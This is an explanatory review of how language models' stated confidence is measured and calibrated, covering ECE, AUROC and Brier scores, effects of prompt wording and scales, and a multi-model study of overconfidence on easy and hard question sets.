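# Stated confidence in language models: whether it is calibrated, and how to keep it attached to answers in summaries

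## What stated confidence is and how calibration is measured

A large language model's stated confidence is the confidence in an answer that it expresses in its output text, as a number or in words. Many papers call this verbalised confidence. A model's answers can be equally fluent whether they are right or wrong, and one remedy is to ask for a number as well. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) prompts models for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". If a model is asked what year the Suez Canal opened and replies with a guess of 1869 and a probability of 0.8, its stated confidence is 0.8.

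The canal did open in 1869, but a single answer, right or wrong, can't show whether 0.8 was the right number, since anyone who is 80% sure should be wrong one time in five. Testing the number requires checking all the answers to which the model attached 0.8. About eight in ten should be right. If only six in ten are, then 0.8 was too high for this model on this kind of question, even though it got the canal right.

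### Stated confidence, token probability and agreement

A figure of 0.8 can also come from inside the model. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step they compute a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole string. Long answers then score low merely for being long, so researchers often take the geometric mean over the $T$ tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$ of the answer, given the text $x$ in front of it:

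$$\text{token probability} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\Big)^{1/T}$$

Token probability measures how likely a string is as a continuation, not how likely it is to be true. "1869" and "in the year 1869" make the same claim with different tokens, and will usually get different scores. The score also depends on the preceding text. Kim and Kang held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only what came before them. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

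Another way to measure confidence is to ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often each answer appears. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the share of the most frequent answer as the confidence, so eight replies of "1869" out of ten give 0.8. The measure is coarse with few samples. With four, for example, it can't take a value between 0.75 and 1. It also measures consistency, and a model can repeat the same wrong answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions. One of them gave nine wrong answers, and for four of those, three further samples all gave the same wrong answer.

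So three procedures can each return 0.8 for the same answer, but their numbers don't necessarily rise and fall together. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* that raw stated confidence had almost no correlation with sample agreement or with signals read from the model's internal states in the small models they examined (up to 7 billion parameters).

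Confidence measures also differ in who can see them. Token probabilities and repeated samples are usually available only to whoever runs the model. Users and programs that take the output receive only the generated text, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. That text may contain a stated number, a hedge (a word or phrase such as "may" or "probably" that weakens commitment to a claim), or no sign of doubt.

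### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right: of the answers it gives at 80%, 80% are correct, and likewise at every other level. In symbols,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, and measuring it takes a large set. If a model's answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, it will still get exactly eight right in only about 30% of batches of ten.

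Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall. A model can have good discrimination without being well calibrated, or the reverse. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes calibration as knowing the average error rate and discrimination as knowing which particular answers are errors.

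Measuring calibration requires two values for each of $n$ answers: a stated confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and a mark $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Multiple-choice and short-answer tests already produce these marks, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that people rarely use them to measure calibration. They checked the public reports on nine recent model releases and found no calibration results in any of them.

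The simplest summary of the two columns is overconfidence, the mean stated confidence minus the accuracy:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

A negative result means underconfidence. The weakness of this figure is that opposite errors cancel, so the difference can be zero even when a model's stated confidence is far too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

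Expected calibration error (ECE) limits the cancelling. It sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, for instance one group for each tenth of the scale, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy within each group, drops the sign, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $\text{conf}_b$ is their mean stated confidence and $\text{acc}_b$ is the fraction that are right. ECE is always at least the size of the overall overconfidence, and the two are equal when the groups are all overconfident or all underconfident.

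Discrimination is measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that rescaling the confidences doesn't change AUROC as long as their order stays the same.

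The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A model that always states complete certainty scores 0 if it is always right and 1 if it is always wrong. A model that always states 0.5 scores 0.25, regardless of how often it is right.

### Two models on ten questions

Two imaginary models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A's stated confidence is 0.70 on every answer. Model B's is 0.95 on eight answers, seven of them right, and 0.60 on the other two, both wrong.

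| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.18 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.164 |

All of Model A's answers fall into one group with a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.70, so its ECE is zero, which is a perfect score. But readers can't tell from the output which three answers to distrust, because the seven right answers and the three wrong ones all have the same confidence. All 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer are therefore ties, and AUROC is 0.5.

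Model B is overconfident at both confidence levels it states. Its eight answers at 0.95 are right 87.5% of the time, a gap of 0.075, and its two answers at 0.60 are both wrong, a gap of 0.60. The average gap, weighted by the share of answers at each level, is $0.8 \times 0.075 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.18$. Its confidence still ranks right answers above wrong ones well. All seven right answers have higher confidence than the two wrong answers at 0.60, which gives 14 correctly ordered pairs, and they tie with the wrong answer at 0.95, which adds 3.5 because each tie counts as half. AUROC is therefore 17.5 out of 21, or 0.83. Checking only the two answers at 0.60 would catch two of the three mistakes.

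Real models can resemble Model B, sometimes in a more extreme form. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra stated beforehand its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its mean stated chance was 0.617 and its success rate was 0.103, yet its AUROC was 0.714.

A confidence ranking with an AUROC in the low 0.7s is much better than chance but still too weak for a filter that people would accept. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* starts from an error rate of 25% and withholds the least confident answers until the rate falls to 5%, which also discards 52% of the correct answers.

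### Why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule

The score goes back to weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau worried that forecasters would learn to write down whatever a scoring system favoured in place of what they expected, which he called "playing the system". Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squared error as a score that gives them no reason to. (He summed it over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his values are double today's.)

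Two lines of algebra show why it works. Let $q$ be the true chance that an answer is right and $p$ the stated one. With chance $q$ the penalty is $(p-1)^2$, and with chance $1-q$ it is $p^2$, so the expected penalty is

$$\begin{aligned} E &= q(p-1)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q \\ &= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q). \end{aligned}$$

The second term does not depend on $p$. The first term is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so stating the true probability is the single best policy. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

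Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. One example is the absolute difference between $p$ and the outcome, without the square. For an answer with a true chance of 0.7, the average penalty is 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1.0, so a model gets a better score by exaggerating. ECE is not proper either, because a model can bring it to zero by stating its overall accuracy on every question, as with Model A.

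### What a lower Brier score does and does not mean

The table above has an oddity in its last row. Model B has the worse calibration and the better Brier score. That is no accident of the numbers. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Group the answers by the confidence stated, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ answers, stated confidence $P_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and let $a$ be the accuracy overall. Then

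$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(P_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is calibration error, computed with squared gaps. Resolution is how much accuracy differs between the groups, which is a form of discrimination, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. Model A scores $0 - 0 + 0.21 = 0.21$, and Model B scores $0.0765 - 0.1225 + 0.21 = 0.164$. Model B does better because its resolution outweighs its calibration error.

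Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they compared stated confidence with sample agreement on 842 questions, after converting verbal confidence labels into probabilities. Stated confidence had about half the ECE of sample agreement (0.037 against 0.070) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The stated confidences were close to the average accuracy, much as Model A's are.

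The Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 0.85 has an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.0575, far below Model A's, simply because it makes fewer mistakes. This makes it risky to treat a Brier ranking as a calibration ranking. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does so in a test of stated confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions. In the paper's own baseline, someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence is uninformative and scores 0.1875, much worse than the best models' 0.103. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of cases. Two models answering the same questions don't quite meet that condition, since each model's score depends on whether its own answers are right.

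The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. For language models, this correction is called recalibration, which means adjusting stated confidences after the fact with a function fitted on answers whose correctness is known. Replacing Model B's 0.95 with 0.875 and its 0.60 with 0 lowers its Brier score to 0.0875, though this overstates the improvement because the function was fitted on the same ten answers. A fair test would use new ones. Model A's constant 0.70 needs no adjustment, and no function of it can separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

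### How the grouping changes the ECE

The choice of groups can determine the ECE. Suppose a model states 0.61 on five answers and gets four right, then states 0.69 on five others and gets two right. If one group covers everything between 0.6 and 0.7, mean confidence is 0.65, accuracy is 0.60 and the ECE is only 0.05. If the two values are in separate groups, the gaps are 0.19 and 0.29, and the ECE is 0.24.

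Using finer groups does not solve this problem when data are scarce. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) explains that many groups show the calibration curve in more detail but leave too few answers in each group to estimate its accuracy. If every answer has its own group, the accuracy in each group is either 0 or 1, and a perfectly calibrated model with confidences close to 0.7 gets an ECE of about 0.42.

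Stated confidence is especially prone to this, because models tend to repeat a few round numbers. Groups that cover equal ranges of confidence can therefore be crowded or nearly empty, while groups with equal numbers of answers divide the same data very differently. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that switching between the two schemes moved the ECE by up to 0.037, with the answers and confidences unchanged. The shift was larger in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), where Claude Sonnet 5 went from 0.075 to 0.156. The paper describes the ordering of models as stable across groupings, which seems generous. Another system, Jev, spread its confidences more evenly and stayed near 0.155 under both schemes, so Sonnet 5's ECE was about half of Jev's under one scheme and about the same under the other.

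*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten groups covering equal ranges of confidence, plus a separate group for answers at exactly 1.0, so that claims of complete certainty aren't grouped with answers in the 0.9s. This is sensible, but the resulting ECE is not quite comparable with one computed from ten groups alone. Small differences in ECE between papers deserve little weight unless the papers group answers the same way. The Brier score and AUROC don't require grouping.

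### What reaches the reader of a summary

The reader of a summary has no access to token probabilities or repeated samples, and sees only the stated confidences that the summary includes. If the summary shortens "the canal opened in 1869 (0.8)" to "the canal opened in 1869", the reader cannot tell that there was any doubt.

How much harm this does depends on discrimination. Replacing Model A's ten numbers with one line at the top, stating that about 70% of its answers are right, would do little harm. A single line would not be enough for Model B, because its two 0.60s mark the answers that need checking, so each has to stay with its answer.

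Studies of whether certainty survives summarising mostly examine the certainty that human authors expressed in the source texts, such as whether the "may" in a medical abstract is still there in the summary, rather than the confidence that models state in their own answers. A model could keep every "may" and still drop a stated confidence of 0.8 when summarising its own answer.

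## How a model is asked for its confidence

The wording of a request affects the confidence that a model states. In the Suez Canal example, the model might have replied 1869 (0.8) to the request "Give your best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is right". If the user asks instead for four guesses, with a probability for each, the model might reply 1869 (0.6), 1871 (0.2), 1859 (0.1) and 1882 (0.05). The top answer is the same, but its stated confidence drops from 0.8 to 0.6. These replies are invented, but experiments since 2023 have found shifts in the same direction. Other parts of the request also affect stated confidence.

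### The first experiments, 2022 and 2023

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, expected that a language model would need training before it could state a calibrated confidence. They trained OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. Each training example paired a question and GPT-3's own answer with a target confidence, either a percentage or one of five words. The target was GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type, whether or not that answer was right. Lin and colleagues concede that under this method "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low target, because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3.

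The trained model then stated its confidence on new kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, its Brier score was 0.220, compared with 0.374 for token probability and 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen on the training questions. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, about the same as the constant (0.153) and worse than token probability (0.104). The model did about equally well whether it stated its confidence in numbers or in words.

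In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues used a different method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. As Kim and Kang describe it, the model first proposes an answer, then the researchers ask it whether that answer is true and read the probability of the token "True". This token probability is the measure of confidence in the answer, and the output text contains no confidence figure.

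Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked five chat models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, for an answer and a probability, without training them for the task. The questions covered trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than what they call the model's conditional probability. They estimated the latter by drawing ten samples and counting how often each answer appeared, because token probabilities were unavailable for many of the models. For ChatGPT on trivia, the ECE was 0.068 for stated confidence, 0.140 for conditional probability and 0.164 for a version of the Kadavath method. Their best-known result therefore compares stated confidence with sample agreement, and provides little evidence about token probability.

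In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong and colleagues (2023) combined asking with sampling. They asked for an answer and a confidence, drew five replies and counted how many agreed with the original answer. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) report in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that asking for more than one guess did best among the ways of asking that Xiong and colleagues tried.

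Merdjanovska and colleagues also found that where sample agreement ranks among confidence measures can depend on how one draws the accuracy curve. They ran five measures on four text-classification tasks with the open model Qwen3-32B, and plotted accuracy against the share of answers withheld, least confident first. Agreement among four samples takes only a few values, so there are few possible cut-offs. Joining those points with straight lines credits the measure with accuracy at cut-offs that nobody can choose. Sample agreement had the largest area under the curve of the five measures (0.808) with straight lines, but the smallest (0.683) with steps.

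### One guess or several, in one reply or two

Tian and colleagues tried the most variations on ChatGPT. Its ECE on the three question sets was:

| Way of asking | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess and a number, one reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses and numbers, one reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| One guess and a phrase, one reply | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
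| One guess, number in a second reply | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Reasoning and one guess, number in a second reply | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |

When a model writes four guesses, it comes up with its own plausible alternatives, like the wrong options on a multiple-choice test. Tian and colleagues took the idea from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. If a test has fixed options, the prompt can also ask for a probability for every option and require them to add up to 1, which rules out giving 0.9 to two competing answers.

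Asking for extra guesses helped most where the confidence stated with a single guess was far too high. GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.201 to 0.056 on SciQ but rose from 0.024 to 0.041 on trivia. The extra guesses seem to lower stated confidence generally more than they help the model tell which answers are wrong, though discrimination also seems to improve slightly in some cases. When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked for two guesses instead of one, ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.202 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.184 to 0.131 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while AUROC rose by 0.03 and 0.02 respectively.

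To calculate ECE for phrases such as "likely", researchers must first assign each phrase a number. Tian and colleagues used a survey of 123 people to assign the numbers behind the values in the table. When they instead assigned each phrase the accuracy of the answers given with it on a separate set of questions, ChatGPT's ECE on SciQ dropped from 0.166 to 0.064. An ECE for phrases therefore depends partly on how the phrases are converted to numbers.

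When ChatGPT gave one guess, asking for its confidence in a second reply made its calibration worse on all three question sets. With two guesses, the difference was smaller, and it disappeared on trivia questions. The published comparison covers only one model, from 2023, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Before the attempt, after the answer or after reasoning

A confidence stated before the attempt is a forecast, like the chances that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave for the 87 open mathematical problems. Such a forecast can help someone decide whether an attempt is worthwhile, but it can't refer to a particular answer, since two attempts may produce different answers.

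A confidence stated after an answer should depend on that answer, but often it barely does. Seo, Lim and Kim (2026), in *ADVICE*, call this failure "answer-independence" and link it to overconfidence. Kim and Kang tested the dependence directly by writing an answer where the model's guess would go and letting the model add only the probability. Right answers received only 0.056 more confidence than wrong answers that another model had given to the same questions. The two confidences were equal in 46% of the pairs, and the wrong answer's was higher in 22%.

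The answer does affect stated confidence, though. When Kim and Kang inserted the right answer to an unrelated question, stated confidence averaged 0.183, compared with 0.761 for plausible wrong answers (the two averages cover different questions). Wording also had an effect. On TriviaQA, stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the standard form of a right answer than for the first alternative spelling or name on the list of accepted answers. Plausible wrong answers got 0.019 more confidence than that alternative. When a model checks answers written elsewhere, some of its confidence will probably reflect phrasing.

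Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning improves calibration. Tian and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning doesn't, although in their results ECE was 0.01 to 0.02 lower with reasoning on each dataset when both conditions used a second reply. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) cites newer work in which reasoning before the answer improved the calibration of stated confidence or token probability. Merdjanovska and colleagues saw little change on their classification tasks. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B's ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.217 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 0.184 to 0.182.

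Reasoning made the token probability of Qwen3-32B's label worse at separating right labels from wrong ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.623 to 0.529, close to chance. A likely explanation is that the model has already settled on a label during its reasoning, so it gives the label's tokens a probability close to 1 whether the label is right or wrong.

### The scale

Most requests for confidence offer a scale from 0 to 100, but models use few of the available values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026; also titled *Rescaling confidence*) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up at least 78% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

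Dai and Wang then compared scales of 0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100, always telling the model that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant absolute certainty. The 0–20 scale did best, with an ECE 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on 0–100 for every model. They recommend it as an alternative to the standard scale.

The advantage nearly disappears for the two models where Dai and Wang also computed ECE with equal numbers of answers in each group. GPT-5.2's ECE on the knowledge questions fell from 0.082 to 0.054 when each group covered an equal range of confidence, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 when each group had the same number of answers. Their main evidence is a different measure, metacognitive efficiency, a ratio meant to show how much of the available information about whether answers are correct is reflected in the stated confidence. It rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, but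 the ratio is hard to interpret because, as printed, the formulas for its numerator and denominator differ only in the threshold between high and low confidence.

The evidence against unusual scales is stronger. On a scale from 60 to 100, models still gave figures near the top, as though 60 still meant 60%, and efficiency fell for all six models. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies were clearly outside the range, and more than half of each model's replies were still multiples of five. Very coarse scales don't seem to help much either. Merdjanovska and colleagues tried 0–9 and found even more crowding than on 0–100, with almost the same area under the accuracy curve.

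### Weighting the digits by their token probabilities

Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a way to get finer figures without changing the request. When a model writes "95", it has also computed probabilities for the other digits it could have written in each place. Their method replaces the written digit with the average over all ten, weighted by those probabilities:

$$\text{confidence (\%)} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

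Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Weighted by probability, the tens contribute 87 and the units 4, so the confidence becomes 91 instead of 95. This sum treats the two digits as independent. An exact calculation would need a separate set of units-digit probabilities for each possible tens digit, but an ordinary interface returns only the set for the tens digit that the model wrote.

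On Qwen3-32B, this raised the number of distinct confidence values per task from at most 12 to at least 630. Calibration and discrimination barely changed, with ECE going from 0.235 to 0.234 and AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670. Asking for two guesses did better on both. The extra values helped in choosing cut-offs, raising the area under the stepped accuracy curve from 0.713 to 0.736. Averaging the stated figures from four samples gave 0.734 but took about four times as much compute.

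The paper's example somewhat overstates the method's practical benefit. To reach 98% accuracy on film reviews, a user would have to withhold 39.7% of the answers with the plain numbers, but only 28.1% with the weighted ones. However, withholding 23.6% with the plain numbers already gives 97.9% accuracy. The method also requires access to token probabilities and a model that writes each digit as a separate token. It combines stated confidence with token probability, so someone who reads only the text still sees the plain number, such as 95.

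### How far the comparison with token probability moves

*Just Ask for Calibration* left the impression that stated confidence is better calibrated than the other available measures. Kim and Kang investigated how much such a conclusion depends on how researchers take the measurements. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations of model and question set. Each model gave a short guess and a probability in one reply. Kim and Kang kept the guess, the mark it received and the probability fixed while they changed the text before the answer.

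The text before the answers changed how token probability ranked them, as well as the level of the scores. Token probability had a mean AUROC of 0.568 when the answers followed the bare question, and 0.757 when they followed the prompt that had produced them. Stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.702 for the same answers, so on average it distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than token probability did after the bare question, but worse than it did after the original prompt.

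Kim and Kang express this as a change in the gap between the two measures. The table shows the average size of that change for each choice they varied. Token probability was read after the bare question, except where the choice being tested was the preceding text.

| Choice | Change in ECE gap | Change in AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the answer | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Exact-match marking instead of a looser rule | 0.181 | 0.033 |
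| How token probabilities are combined | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| Formula for calibration error | at most 0.027 | – |

The gaps averaged 0.304 in ECE and 0.145 in AUROC after the bare question, so the preceding text alone can change a gap by about as much as the gap itself. The better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations under ECE and in 8 under AUROC, counting only reversals unlikely to be due to statistical noise. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, up to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller in multiple-choice format, where the better measure under AUROC never changed.

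Kim and Kang built up the prompt piece by piece to find which words were responsible. Changing the label before the answer from "Answer:" to "Guess:" raised the AUROC of token probability by 0.062. An instruction to give only a short guess added 0.109, and the rest of the reply template added 0.040. The request for a probability changed it by −0.002. The size of each effect depends on the order in which the pieces are added, but the instruction to be brief had the largest effect in both orders they tried. This makes sense because a model given a bare question may tend to open with a full sentence, which makes a short answer like "1869" an unlikely way to begin.

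The main experiment held stated confidence fixed by design, so all the changes in its results came from token probability or from how answers were marked. Kim and Kang used one wording of the confidence request plus a 0–100 variant, without reasoning. Their results undermine general claims that stated confidence beats token probability, or the reverse, but they don't show how much stated confidence would vary with other wordings.

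### Replies without a usable number

Kim and Kang drop replies that contain no number or whose answer runs on until the length limit. In the main experiment, this removed at most about 10% of a model's replies. The highest loss occurred where long answers to the misconception questions often left no room for the probability. With the 0–100 scale, they accepted only replies with the label "Probability:", which left 26% of Llama-3-8B's replies. Dai and Wang also exclude replies in the wrong format. In a pilot without the instruction to give a whole number, about 8% of replies contained something else, such as "85–90".

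Dropping replies biases the sample unless the dropped replies resemble the rest. Long answers may well come from harder or vaguer questions, so dropping them could leave a sample that is too easy.

Refusals pose a similar problem. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions, states 0.8 each time, gets 72 right and refuses the other ten questions. If the tester drops the refusals, ECE is 0 and AUROC is 0.5. If the tester counts them as wrong answers with a confidence of 0, ECE is still 0 but AUROC rises to 0.68, because the ten refusals now rank below every right answer. If the tester counts them as wrong but the software fills in a confidence of 0.5, AUROC is again 0.68 and ECE becomes 0.05. Each rule may suit some purpose, but figures computed under different rules aren't comparable.

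### What a calibration figure must report

Kim and Kang reviewed twelve published studies that compare stated confidence with a measure based on token probabilities or samples. The studies contain fifteen such measures, and for four of them the paper doesn't fully state the prompt and the position of the answer. Kim and Kang's own checklist asks researchers to report:

- the prompt and the sampling settings that produced the answer;
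- that the token probability and the mark both refer to the model's own answer;
- the full text before the answer when reading its token probability, and where the answer starts;
- how they combine the probabilities of several tokens;
- the marking rule and the answer format;
- a ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE;
- the formula for ECE and its groups;
- confidence intervals for the difference between the measures, with no winner named unless the intervals support it under both texts compared;
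- the source and exact wording of any answer they supply to the model.

To make stated-confidence figures comparable across papers, each paper should report the confidence scale and the meaning of its end points, the number of guesses, whether the model reasoned first, and whether it gave its confidence before or after the answer and in the same reply or a separate one. Each paper should also report how any confidence phrases were converted to numbers, how many replies were unreadable or refusals, and how these were scored. Measures with the same name may also be calculated differently. Tian and colleagues describe expected calibration error (ECE) as an average "(squared)" error, so it is unclear whether their values follow the usual absolute-gap formula.

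If researchers published every question, answer, mark and stated confidence, others could regroup the answers or mark them again, which would settle many of these doubts. Kim and Kang release their prompts, labels and model outputs. Checking the effect of a different prompt still requires running the model again.

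## Stated confidence against accuracy on easy and hard tasks

A model's stated confidence can be too low on one set of questions and too high on another, even when the request is worded the same way. In one experiment, models stated an average confidence of just over 80% on each of two sets of questions, but got 94% of one set right and 59% of the other. Psychologists have known about a similar pattern in people since the 1970s. They call it the hard-easy effect, because people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

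### Eleven models on six question sets

In that experiment, Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to eleven models: Claude Haiku 3, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They preregistered their analysis plan. The models all date from 2024 or 2025 and newer generations have replaced them, so the pattern is now more interesting than the exact percentages.

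On multiple-choice questions, each model reasoned briefly, chose an option and gave every option a probability. The probability of the chosen option counted as its stated confidence. Across all question sets, mean stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. (Pooling the paper's results for each model gives about 81% and 72% instead, but the gap is 9 points either way.)

The gap looks very different from one question set to the next. These are averages over the eleven models:

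| Question set | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (SciQ) | 96.2 | 91.0 | −5.2 |
| Reading passages (SAT-EN) | 94.4 | 82.0 | −12.4 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82.0 | 92.4 | 10.5 |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT-AR) | 58.6 | 84.0 | 25.5 |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 53.4 | 60.6 | 7.2 |
| Hallucination detection (HaluEval) | 52.1 | 68.9 | 16.8 |

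Ten of the eleven models, all but the smaller Llama model, were underconfident on both the science and the reading questions. Anyone who tested only those two sets would have concluded that language models are underconfident, so the headline figure of 9 points depends heavily on the mix of questions. In this mix, 40% of the questions were true-or-false trivia.

The logic puzzles come from the American law school admission test. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and the two Gemini models got between 95% and 97% right, with a mean stated confidence of 94%. The other seven models got between 29% and 45% right, yet their mean stated confidence was still 78%. The same puzzles were therefore easy for the first group and very hard for the second, whose accuracy was 59 points lower but whose stated confidence was only 16 points lower.

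In hallucination detection, the models didn't answer any questions. Each model saw an answer prepared in advance, which the prompt described as the model's own, and stated the probability that it was correct. The "accuracy" on this set is the share of prepared answers that were correct, about 52%, so it doesn't indicate how hard the task was for a model. A model that recognised every false answer would also have stated a mean confidence of about 52%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, so it expressed high confidence in nearly everything it saw, whereas o3 averaged 54% with an ECE of 0.02.

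Data cleaning may also have affected the results. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions to which all eleven models gave a usable reply, so one unreadable reply removed a question for every model. This left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. Leaving these replies out could make the models look slightly more confident than they were.

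### LifeEval, a test with adjustable difficulty

Comparing question sets is a weak test of the hard-easy effect because sets such as logic puzzles and science questions differ in many ways besides difficulty. The comparison is also partly circular. If a model happens to do badly on a set, its low accuracy makes the set look hard and also makes the model look overconfident.

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to avoid both problems. Each question works as follows:

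1. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. It also gives a radius of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.
2. The model guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the chance that the guess is within that radius of the true age.
3. The researchers use the life tables of the US Social Security Administration to calculate the actual chance that the guess is within the radius.
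4. They compare the actual chance with the stated one.

For a guess of age $k$ and a radius of $r$ years, the actual chance is

$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, d_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$, and $d_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. Suppose a woman has reached 100, and that women of her age have a 35% chance of dying each year. (The real figure changes with age.) A guess of 101 with a radius of 1 covers deaths at 100, 101 and 102. The chances are 0.35, $0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.228$ and $0.65^2 \times 0.35 = 0.148$, which add up to about 0.73. A model that stated 0.90 would be overconfident by 0.17.

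The life tables give the actual chance that each guess is right, so there is no need to wait for the outcome. For each question, Michael and colleagues find the guess with the highest chance of success and define difficulty as 1 minus that chance, a measure that doesn't depend on the models' replies. For example, it is hard to guess a young man's age at death to within a year, but easy to guess an 80-year-old man's to within 20 years.

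The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the eleven models came close, at 53.0% to 54.6%, and the smaller Llama model reached 48.4%. The large differences between models were in their stated confidence.

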